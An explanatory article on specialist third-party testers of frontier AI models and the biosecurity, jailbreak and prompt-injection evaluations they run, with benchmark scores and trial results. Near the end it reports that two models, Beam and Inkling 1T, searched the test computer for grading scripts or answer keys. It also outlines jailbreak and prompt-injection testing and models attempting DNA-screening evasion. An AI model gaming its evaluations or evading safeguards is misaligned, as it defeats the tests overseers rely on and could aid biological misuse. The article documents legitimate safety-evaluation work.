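# Specialist contractors and smaller third-party testers of frontier AI models

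## Who tests frontier models from outside, and what they test

Developers (the companies that train and release AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) test their advanced models for dangerous abilities before release. They do most of this testing themselves but bring in outsiders for part of it. A biosecurity group might check whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, a security company might check whether it can break into computer systems, and a startup might check whether a user can talk it out of its safety rules. These specialist testers are firms and nonprofits that each work mainly in one field of risk, and the developer may or may not pay for their work.

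Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best, so models lose the label over time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI launched it in 2023 but is now far behind the best models.

The public learns about these tests mostly from system cards, the documents developers publish with their models to report tests and safety measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic ran most of the reported evaluations itself, and outside testers contributed to particular parts.

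### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio worked with the Center for AI Safety to build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard virology questions with images. Human experts averaged 0.22 on it, and Anthropic reported 0.58 for Mythos 5.1. Cybersecurity evaluations often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string.

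Developers train released models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them, so a member of the public may not get the help that a high score suggests. Safeguard tests check whether those protections work. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes one set of prompts about material that a model should withhold from the general public, and another set of 144 prompts about harmless biology that it should always answer. Without the harmless set, a model that refused everything would get full marks. When SecureBio ran BioTIER on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model answered 99% of the harmless prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones. The best performers refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts.

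In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries to find failures. They often look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help its safeguards should block. For example, a tester might write a chemical compound in an unusual notation or gradually get past the safeguards over a long conversation.

Developers do not use the term "red teaming" consistently. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses it for stress-testing safeguards, and uses "subject-matter expert probing" for sessions in which biologists try out their own scenarios and grade the model's help. Anthropic calls a very similar exercise expert red teaming. Anyone comparing two system cards therefore has to check what the testers did.

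Those experts grade uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with their other tools. The direct way to measure it is a trial in which only some participants have the model. A cheaper way is to ask experts for a rating. Anthropic used a scale from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insight of the kind a world-leading expert could give). Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. With panels this small, the result depends a good deal on who is on them.

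### Which version of the model

Training continues until shortly before launch, so outside testers usually work on a snapshot, a version of the model saved at a given point in its training. The snapshot may differ from the released model. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the testers had several snapshots during the assessment and based their results on the one they understood to be representative of the launch model.

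The testers also had a helpful-only model (SecureBio calls it "railfree"), a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In one SecureBio task, the model has to design DNA sequences that get past the screening DNA synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. The launch candidate refused outright. The railfree version found a known method that evaded a commercial screening algorithm on most attempts, though SecureBio judged the method inconvenient to carry out in practice. Testing only the launch candidate would not have revealed this ability. In another pre-release assessment, SecureBio got so many refusals on a protein-design task that it could not take the analysis much further.

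Helpful-only models are also imperfect for testing. Anthropic noticed that its own helpful-only model refused, or did worse than it should have, on a small fraction of biology tasks.

Results also depend on elicitation, the effort, tools and prompting that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Anthropic's red teamers, for instance, generally had a model with extended thinking time, web search and research tools. Someone typing the same questions into a basic chat window would probably have gotten weaker answers. A reader cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model is weak or the tester did not try hard enough.

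### The testers

The trade is small. The main names, with a piece of work for each where one is on the public record:

| Kind | Tester | Field | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity nonprofit | SecureBio | Biological misuse | Pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Offensive-security firm | Irregular | Hacking ability | Assessment of GPT-5 |
| Red-teaming startup | Gray Swan | Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Attacks on GPT-6 Astra |
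| Consultancies and contractors | Deloitte, Signature Science | Biology | Virology tasks for Anthropic |
| | Frontier Design Group | Biology | Team exercise for Anthropic |
| | Faculty | Misuse testing | |

Prompt injection, listed in Gray Swan's row, is related to jailbreaking. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read while working for someone else.

METR and Apollo Research also appear frequently in the same system cards. METR studies how much a model can do on its own, including how long a task it can complete, and Apollo looks for scheming, in which a model hides what it is doing from the people overseeing it. Brundage and colleagues group METR, Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular together as specialised private evaluators. But METR and Apollo mostly worry about the model's own conduct, while the testers in the table mostly worry about people misusing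 it. Hacking raises both concerns, because a model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous whether the model or a person picks the target.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are public agencies, and some of their exercises have involved deeper access than private testers usually get. They also publish their own work. The UK institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 included 95 narrow hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty and simulated multi-step attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Brundage and colleagues argue against leaving all testing to government institutes, because most governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts or to move at the industry's speed. They also worry about private testers, who depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes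 for money.

### Building a test, running a test, giving a judgement

When a developer announces that it "worked with" an outside group, the group may have done any of three quite different jobs.

An outside tester may build a test that the developer then runs itself. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped Anthropic develop two long virology tasks in which a model plans the steps of acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic ran the tasks and treated any score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic concluded that the model may be able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. Helping to build the tasks does not commit the three organizations to that conclusion. A builder also does not control whether the developer keeps using its test. Anthropic intends to drop a SecureBio evaluation on DNA screening because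 it doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically.

An outside group may also run a test for the developer. In an exercise that Frontier Design Group ran with Anthropic, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to plan a defence against a fictional engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' plans scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably distinguish them from the others. Frontier Design Group interpreted this to mean that the model had largely closed the gap in expertise, and Anthropic agreed. The outside interpretation has some value, but Anthropic published it in its own document.

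Giving an independent judgement is the most demanding job, because the tester picks the methods, interprets the results and puts its own name to a conclusion. SecureBio did this with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its report includes two unflattering findings, the 66% refusal rate and its own biologists' view that the model gave experts "meaningful" uplift on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. It also found that the model still needed human input because its judgement was limited.

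Only this last job gives an outsider a second opinion on the developer's safety claims. A good test from a respected builder can greatly improve the developer's own assessment, but the developer still makes that assessment.

### What developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, sorts the same work into three purposes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): confirmation, robustness and supplementation. The paper gives the view of the testers' customers, and it is cautious. It recommends outside assessment "where appropriate" and never as a replacement for internal work.

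Confirmation means checking what the developer has already done. The outsider can re-run important tests, ask whether a test measures what it is supposed to, or check whether the results support the decision to release. OpenAI hired outside assessors to do this kind of work for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The company had trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible to see how far a malicious user could get. Few outsiders have the computing resources to repeat that training, so the assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results. OpenAI changed the process in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions. The Forum concedes that a review on paper cannot catch faults that appear only when somebody runs the test.

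Robustness means examining the same question with different methods. An assessor may use its own evaluations, as SecureBio does, or try to break the safeguards. An answer is more credible if two groups reach it by different methods. Failure to find a jailbreak is much weaker evidence, because it depends on the testers' skill and patience, and many more people will be looking after release.

Supplementation means buying outside expertise or extra labor. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test that the developer's staff could not, or a security firm might judge whether a hacking result would matter in a real attack. The Frontier Model Forum says such work is less about evaluating safety claims than about filling gaps. Much of what specialist testers do is supplementation, especially building tests. Running a test can serve either robustness or supplementation, depending on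 who chose the method.

### From first contact to published paragraph

Outside testing before release is largely voluntary, and only the developer knows when a new model will be ready, so the developer normally approaches a tester and they agree on a scope. For an independent evaluation, OpenAI lets the outside team choose its methods and expects a finding about a particular capability or risk.

OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements that also cover publication. The company offers all of them compensation, either as direct payment or as credit for using its models, though some decline. The compensation never depends on the results. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no funding for other engagements. It discloses whether each engagement was funded.

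Then the two sides settle what the tester will see. SecureBio asks for a snapshot as close as possible to the launch version, and for one without filters or safety training. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside groups early snapshots and some of its own results, and let the biology and cybersecurity testers try the model with and without safeguards. The work generally happens at a distance, through a connection to the developer's servers. (The "embedded assessors" in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) are a recent departure from this.)

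Testing can be hurried. Brundage and colleagues found that access rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch. By the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers sometimes had only days and often shared a single connection with a usage cap, which rules out large tests. On GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio used four sets of knowledge questions and three sets of longer computer tasks, and its scientists also questioned the model by hand. OpenAI suggested ways to get the most out of the model, but SecureBio chose the methods. Testing can also continue after launch. SecureBio ran the BioTIER safeguard test only after the model had been released to a limited group of users.

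Developers read outside testers' reports before they are published. OpenAI reviews and approves assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. SecureBio, which follows the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard on access, independence and transparency, lets developers point out confidential business information but does not let them remove unfavourable findings. How compatible these two policies are depends on the contract.

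The published account of an outsider's testing may be very short. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Gray Swan's contribution takes up two paragraphs and a chart. Gray Swan tried 1,810 prompt-injection attacks on a version of the model with its safeguards on, in coding, tool-use and computer-use settings. With 15 attempts allowed per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5%, against 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not say in that account how long Gray Swan had the model, or on what terms.

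## 2022–2023: individual experts and the first specialist contracts

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and that month began recruiting outsiders to test it. More than 50 experts took part before the model launched in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, their fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, and cybersecurity, as well as law, education, healthcare and economics. Most were individuals whom OpenAI chose for their research or work experience, not firms with their own testing methods.

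Murgia interviewed more than a dozen of the testers for *OpenAI's red team* (Financial Times, 2023). They each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model, and most earned about $100 an hour. If those terms were typical, OpenAI paid roughly $50,000 to $200,000 for the whole group's time. The testers included a community-college English teacher, the co-founder of a video startup and a Nairobi lawyer, who was the only African. OpenAI admitted that its selection favored people with advanced degrees and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and probably favored risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

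The experts tested several versions of GPT-4. One, which OpenAI called GPT-4-early, followed instructions but had minimal safety measures, so it served roughly the purpose that helpful-only models serve now. Later versions had some of the protections OpenAI was building for launch. Testing went in rounds. OpenAI guessed which areas were riskiest, the experts probed them, OpenAI added protections, and the experts tried again.

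The testers put the same questions about weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, sometimes by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was that the model could collect public but hard-to-find information and explain it to a non-expert. But many of GPT-4's answers were too vague to use, and the longer ones tended to contain more mistakes. The comparison with search engines was an informal baseline, since the testers picked the questions themselves and OpenAI published no scores.

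Cybersecurity contractors found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in a program if the code was short enough for it to process at once, but it was poor at writing attacks that exploited them. It could draft a convincing phishing email if the tester supplied background on the target. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and found it ineffective at these tasks. The center had neither the final version nor the ability to train the model further, and OpenAI conceded that a reliable judgement would need both.

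The chemistry results are less clear. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, told Murgia that GPT-4 had suggested an entirely new nerve agent and, once he connected it to scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers, had found a place to make it. But OpenAI wrote that red teamers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. White may have had a different version or better tools, or he and OpenAI may have meant different things by a new substance, but neither account has enough detail to tell. The testers who looked at national security also disagreed about how safe the model was, although several noticed its answers becoming much safer over the months.

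The exercise was based on the belief that an expert could discover a dangerous ability by talking to the model. This was a sensible place to start, because developers did not know what a model like GPT-4 could do in most specialist fields, and a chemist could recognise a useful answer that an engineer at OpenAI would miss. OpenAI valued the method for finding problems but said it was not a comprehensive evaluation of the risks.

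### Anthropic hires Gryphon Scientific

Anthropic tried the same approach in a single field, with a specialist firm. Gryphon Scientific was a US consultancy that had worked on biosecurity and public health since 2005. In 2016 the National Institutes of Health had it weigh the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research on potential pandemic pathogens, according to Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection*. (Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily.)

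Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes six months in which the company spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who tested whether its model could help someone design or acquire a biological weapon. The experts and Anthropic first worked out which information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate it must be to do harm. One alarming answer is rarely enough for an attacker, who needs many correct ones in a row. The experts then learned to talk to the model and jailbreak it, using a secure connection without the monitoring that covered public users.

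Anthropic did not name the firm in that post, but Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) identified it as Gryphon. Gryphon's founder, Rocco Casagrande, told a US Senate forum in December that Anthropic had approached Gryphon first, and that Gryphon had been working with AI developers since February (*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, 2023).

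His staff wrote several dozen questions covering the whole technical path to a biological weapon. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so they asked every question at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always.

Gryphon and the developers also tested versions that simulated the models as they had been several months or a year earlier, asking more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. The older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande thought his team would probably have called the risk low a year earlier, and that models able to give real help might exist within another year. This comparison was probably the most informative part of the project, because it measured how the models had changed and didn't rely only on impressions.

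The two accounts differ somewhat in tone. Casagrande told the senators that the models gave useful, accurate and detailed information at every step of the path. Anthropic wrote that its models sometimes produced expert-level knowledge, but not often in most of the areas studied. It thought the help they gave an attacker beyond the internet alone was probably small but growing fairly fast, and could become a real danger in two to three years.

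Anthropic also reported that changes to training reduced harmful answers, and that filters made it harder to get many pieces of expert-level information in a row. It called the details highly sensitive and withheld the questions, the scores and the areas where the model had done well, though it briefed government and other developers. It declined Semafor's request for more information. Anthropic had good reason for the secrecy, but the public was left with only two summaries, one from Anthropic and one from the firm it had hired.

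### The White House commitments and OpenAI's roster

On July 21, 2023, five days before Anthropic's post, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary promises to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) commits them to internal and external red teaming in areas that include biological, chemical and radiological risks and hacking. For major releases, they also promised to draw on "independent domain experts" and publish reports on their safety evaluations. KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* notes that this was the first time all seven had agreed to let outsiders test systems before release.

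The promises had large gaps. They covered only models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company that only matched GPT-4 had no obligations under them. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, noted that the companies had not settled who would audit the technology or hold them accountable. The text also did not define "independent", set a minimum amount of testing time or access, or give the experts a right to publish. A company could plausibly claim compliance after hiring a few scientists for a week under a confidentiality agreement.

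The companies also promised bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses. Public jailbreak contests later used this approach on a much larger scale.

That September, OpenAI launched the Red Teaming Network, a standing list of experts it could call on throughout a model's development instead of assembling a new group before each launch (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts*, 2023). OpenAI (2023) said it would pay members for the time they spent on projects and that they would work under non-disclosure agreements. Some of the work might stay confidential indefinitely, but members were free to publish their other research.

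Members could commit as little as five to ten hours a year, and OpenAI did not promise to include them in testing every model. It sought people in about 30 fields, from chemistry and cybersecurity to child safety and anthropology, and did not require experience with AI.

The network gave OpenAI a much wider range of expertise than it could sensibly employ. But someone who spends five hours a year testing will struggle to learn how to draw out a model's full capabilities. Anthropic thought this took experts in a single field more than 100 hours of collective work. OpenAI described the network as a complement to third-party audits, not a replacement for them.

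### Why conversations gave way to experiments

An expert can find out by questioning a model that it knows something dangerous, but cannot easily show this way whether that knowledge makes any difference. Casagrande also took his concerns to the White House. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes him arriving with a box of a dozen test tubes containing the ingredients for a potential pandemic agent, based on a chatbot's recipe. This must have been persuasive, but officials could not learn from it whether a determined person with a search engine would have managed just as well.

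Sceptics made this point at the time. Semafor's reporter saw too little evidence that chatbots increased the risk of bioterrorism compared with ordinary search. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the US and Soviet programs, argued that a chatbot could not replace hands-on skill acquired in a laboratory. Expert red teaming could not test either objection because it included no comparison group or laboratory work.

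Comparing models was just as difficult. If one biologist is alarmed by a model in March and another is unimpressed by a different model in September, the second model may be weaker, or the second biologist may be harder to impress, worse at prompting or interested in different questions. OpenAI recognised the problem in the GPT-4 system card, which called for sturdier evaluations and more concrete measurements across different language models.

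Casagrande told the senators that a major shortcoming of the work so far was that no comparison had been large enough. He described a preliminary one that the research organisation RAND had run with Gryphon. Teams of similar experience planned a biological attack on paper, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. There were few teams, but those with the chatbot did significantly better on the operational side of the plan, though not on the science. OpenAI later summarised RAND's published conclusion as the much less alarming finding that language models did not yet increase access to information.

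A larger experiment followed in January 2024, again with Gryphon's help. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes how 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university biology course each completed five research tasks. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to have GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to have only the internet. Gryphon wrote the tasks and the marking scheme, and the expert graders did not know which answers came from people who had access to GPT-4.

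On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by an average of 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most mild uplift. The trial was too small to detect anything but a very large effect, so it did not show that GPT-4 was harmless. The two groups' results cannot be compared directly, because the biologists had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students lost time trying to get around refusals.

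OpenAI could at least repeat this experiment on a later model with the same tasks and marking scheme, and it had a control group for comparison. It also learned that such trials are expensive. Participants needed background checks, and the biologists worked under supervision at a secure site without their phones. Each repetition would expose another group of people to dangerous information. OpenAI also did not know how large an improvement should cause concern, and more careful marking could not settle that question. Later biological benchmarks, which used fixed sets of questions and cost less to run, took over much of the routine work.

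Developers kept the expert conversations but gave them a smaller role. More than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries explored GPT-4o, and OpenAI turned the risks they identified into structured measurements, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*. In 2025 Anthropic likewise used expert opinions alongside small controlled studies. The experts disagreed about how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improved, according to Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*.

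Companies still hire individuals on confidential terms. In The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), the Stanford microbiologist David Relman recalls testing a chatbot in the summer of 2025 and being so disturbed by its attack plan that he went for a walk to clear his head. The company, which he could not name, added some safeguards, but he thought them insufficient.

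Outside experts and developers also still disagree about how dangerous model outputs are. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT who has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI, thought a biologist could easily adapt a toxin recipe from Claude for use against people. Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford replied that plausible text is very different from what someone would need to act. Transcripts alone are unlikely to settle the disagreement.

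### Gryphon becomes part of Deloitte

On April 29, 2024, a little over a year after Gryphon began working with AI developers, Deloitte (2024) announced that it had bought substantially all of the firm's assets and was taking on its team. Washington Technology's *Deloitte acquires public health research firm* (2024) reported that the parties had not disclosed the terms. The buyer was Deloitte's government practice, and its announcement was mostly about serving federal agencies. Chatbot testing was one of the firm's attractions, along with disease detection and emergency planning.

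Gryphon's expertise seems to have survived the move to Deloitte. The speaker page *Rocco Casagrande*, for the January 2026 technology event CES, lists him as a managing director at Deloitte. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) records that Deloitte graded an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Gryphon had done much the same job for OpenAI, and Deloitte continued it in its later work on Anthropic's virology tasks.

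A large consultancy has advantages for a developer because it can probably survive a gap between contracts and add staff more easily than a small specialist can. But AI testing is a tiny part of Deloitte's business, and the firm may give other work priority. Deloitte also notes in its announcement that accounting rules may prevent it from offering some services to clients whose accounts it audits. Gryphon was not part of an accounting group and had no such clients.

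## 2023–2026: testing for biological and chemical misuse

SecureBio built many of the tests that replaced the expert conversations of 2022 and 2023. The nonprofit tripled its staff in 2025. *2025 in Review*, by SecureBio's directors, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as developers that have cited the nonprofit's tests in system cards or risk frameworks. Among other groups, Deloitte and Signature Science have helped Anthropic build long virology tasks, Nemesys Insights writes prompts and marking schemes about biological attacks, and Active Site runs trials with people in a laboratory.

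Nobody can test directly whether a model would help someone make a weapon, so all of these groups use indirect tests. The cheapest is a set of exam questions that a computer can mark. In the most realistic, people work in a laboratory for weeks, and developers may have replaced the model by the time the test ends.

### Question sets

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Its 322 questions describe practical problems in a virology laboratory, often with a photograph or microscope image, and the model must pick out the correct statements about each. The questions cover methods useful for both legitimate research and misuse, but SecureBio left out general molecular biology and anything openly hazardous. The test's writers also wanted questions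 that a web search would not answer, as Ho and Berg explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025).

Each question has four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every correct one and no others. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right about one time in 16 and a ten-statement question about one time in 1,000.

Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-fields. The scoring gives no partial credit, which lowers the average: a virologist who judges five statements out of six correctly gets the same zero as one who gets them all wrong. The baseline allows a comparison between people and models under the same rules, but it doesn't measure how often virologists are wrong in the laboratory.

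Models passed the experts quickly. GPT-4o already matched the median virologist, according to SecureBio's Bryce Cai, in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (2025). In the spring of 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the experts on the questions they had answered, as the forum post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* relates. Scores have kept rising since:

| Who took the test | Score | Who ran it |
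|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own sub-fields | 22.1% | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety |
| OpenAI o3 (2025) | 43.8% | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | 58% | Anthropic |

GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every virologist who had taken the test. Anthropic itself ran the test on Mythos 5.1 and may have used different settings, so the four-point gap between that model and GPT-5.6 Sol may not mean much.

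In July 2026 SecureBio released a second version with 279 questions, of which 107 need no images. Reflection AI, a developer whose model weights anyone can download, ran those 107 on 13 open models for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, Inkling 1T 55.5%, and Reflection's own Beam 52%, against 21.1% for experts on the same subset. These figures are not comparable with those in the table because they exclude the image questions. But they show that people can download models that score more than twice as high as experts on practical virology, and the filters that OpenAI and Anthropic put around their own models don't apply to these.

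SecureBio has built three companions to the VCT:

- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions about routine laboratory work.
- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has 100 questions about viruses that biosecurity experts consider especially worrying.
- World-Class Biology has 96 open-ended research questions that only a handful of specialists in the world could be expected to answer.

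Biologists with doctorates averaged less than 14% on World-Class Biology, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%. On the human pathogen test, where the median expert scored less than 31%, all 13 open models scored between 48% and 61%. Beam came first on that test but eighth on molecular biology, and one percentage point separated the top five, so the exact ranking means little.

Refusals make the scores harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the human pathogen questions. SecureBio therefore also scores models on only the questions they answered, but these may well be easier or less sensitive than the rest. By that measure, Opus 4 was one of the two best models on the human pathogen test, though its score was based on less than 10% of the questions.

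### Long answers and plans on paper

Unlike multiple-choice tests, long-form tests ask a model to write the kind of text an attacker might want. Experts then judge how good the text is. The virology tasks that Deloitte and Signature Science helped build for Anthropic are long-form tests.

Nemesys Insights designed the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3) to fix several faults in existing question sets. Its staff and a colleague from Frontier Design Group describe the first trial run in Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*. They objected that most tests check only whether an answer is right, when what matters is whether the model helps more than a search engine. Most tests also ignore the parts of an attack that have little to do with biology, such as choosing a target or avoiding detection.

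B3 has 1,010 open-ended prompts in nine categories that run from the decision to seek a weapon to its use. The team kept prompts that people could not easily answer with ordinary search tools. B3 includes no reference answers, which makes it less dangerous if it leaks and leaves developers no answer key to train on, but people have to grade the responses.

For the trial run, the team used an open model that refused 8.1% of the prompts. The researchers would have expected a safe model to refuse most of them, even with jailbreaks, and they withheld the model's name because publishing it might have helped someone misuse it. Fifteen experts, including microbiologists, biodefense specialists and people who study covert operations, rated the answers. The average scores were 7.3 out of 10 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for risk to society, where 10 means a high probability of harm.

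About 10% of the answers were hazardous, accurate and complete by the more cautious of two thresholds, and 1% by the more permissive one. Ackerman and colleagues gave the model an overall B+ on the cautious threshold and an A- on the permissive one, and judged the risk relatively low.

The underlying numbers are more useful than the grades. If a worrying answer is either hazardous or both accurate and complete, the cautious threshold catches 48% of them instead of 10%. Both figures counted toward the B+. The trial had no comparison group, so the team did not measure what people could do with and without the model. It inferred uplift from its earlier check, which found that search engines did poorly on these prompts. Still, the trial usefully showed that the model was usually right but often left things out, which no multiple-choice score could have shown.

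Nemesys also wrote the marking scheme for a small planning trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, another open model, and they could consult nothing else. Nemesys left several important steps out of the marking scheme so that it would not be a hazard.

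Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. This seems fair for the typical participant, but the trial could not measure uplift over the internet alone because everyone in it had a model. The score of 56 deserves more attention than an outlier usually gets, because the best participant matters more than the average one when the concern is a rare and catastrophic crime.

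### Agent tasks

*ABC-Bench*, a 2026 paper by Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues from SecureBio and Active Site, tested eight models on three tasks that correspond to steps on a possible path to obtaining a dangerous DNA sequence. The models worked as agents, which can run programs, search the web, check their own results and try again. Software graded the work against fixed criteria and gave partial credit.

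Experts spent 175 hours on the human comparison. Participants had a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of laboratory experience, and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task, earned $200 for each one they finished, and could not use AI.

| Task | What the agent does | Experts' average | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
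| Fragment Design | Divides a DNA sequence into pieces that a supplier can make and a laboratory can join | 0.33 | 1.00 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Liquid Handling Robot | Writes code for a robot that joins pieces of DNA | 0.20 | 1.00 (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Screening Evasion | Disguises a sequence from DNA screening | 0.22 | 0.78 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Opus 4.6 refused more than half of its attempts at Fragment Design, so its perfect score covers only the rest.

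The team also checked whether the robot code worked on a real robot. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the program from webcam photographs of the robot's deck and a supplier's instructions for a harmless DNA kit. A human assistant loaded the program and passed back any error messages but did not correct the code. All three attempts produced the right DNA. The model did worse in simulation, probably because it did not always test its own work there. A low score on an agent task can therefore result from untested work, a problem that a little human supervision would remove.

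The comparison with experts is less impressive than it looks. Between 9 and 13 people completed each task, and some lost marks for programming mistakes. A molecular biologist dividing up a DNA sequence would normally use a specialised design tool or do it by hand rather than write a Python script. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future experts work with their usual tools. ABC-Bench shows that models beat biologists at biology tasks set as coding exercises. This matters because an agent would do the work as code anyway, but it does not show that models beat biologists at their jobs.

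Open models do well too. When Reflection AI ran Fragment Design on 13 of them, three succeeded on every attempt. Its staff also read the agents' work and noticed that some models were reasoning about how they would be graded. Beam and Inkling 1T went furthest, searching the test computer for files that looked like grading scripts or expected answers. They found nothing useful, but if an answer key had been left where they could find it, their scores would have meant very little.

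SecureBio has since added harder agent tasks. In one, the agent must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific paper alone. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered an average of 82% of the original tools' performance.

### Getting past DNA-synthesis screening

DNA suppliers screen customers' orders, and this is one of the few safeguards that still works if an attacker has a capable model without restrictions. Testers therefore want to know whether a model could defeat it. In the Screening Evasion task, the agent must alter a sequence so that screening software no longer recognises it, and explain how a laboratory could recover the original.

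Models did worst on this task. The other two use publicly available methods, but the published literature does not explain how to do this one, so the agent has to come up with its own method. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.39, just above the middle of the expert group. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.78, higher than any expert.

The developers' safeguards made a large difference. Liu and colleagues had worded the task to conceal its purpose, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 detected it and refused every time. The older Claude Sonnet 4 never refused. This is an improvement, but outsiders can't tell how good the newer models are at the task unless they get a helpful-only version, as SecureBio did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusal counts can also mislead. GPT-5.5 wholly or partly refused 23% of its attempts but usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway.

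The *Beam Model Technical Report* used a different scoring method, with three AI models as judges. Kimi K3 led the open models with an average of 46.2%. Beam averaged 27.9% and never refused. Counting only the best of its three attempts at each sequence raises Beam's score to 51.6%. This higher score is probably closer to what an attacker would get, since attackers could try many times, but only if they could tell which attempt was best.

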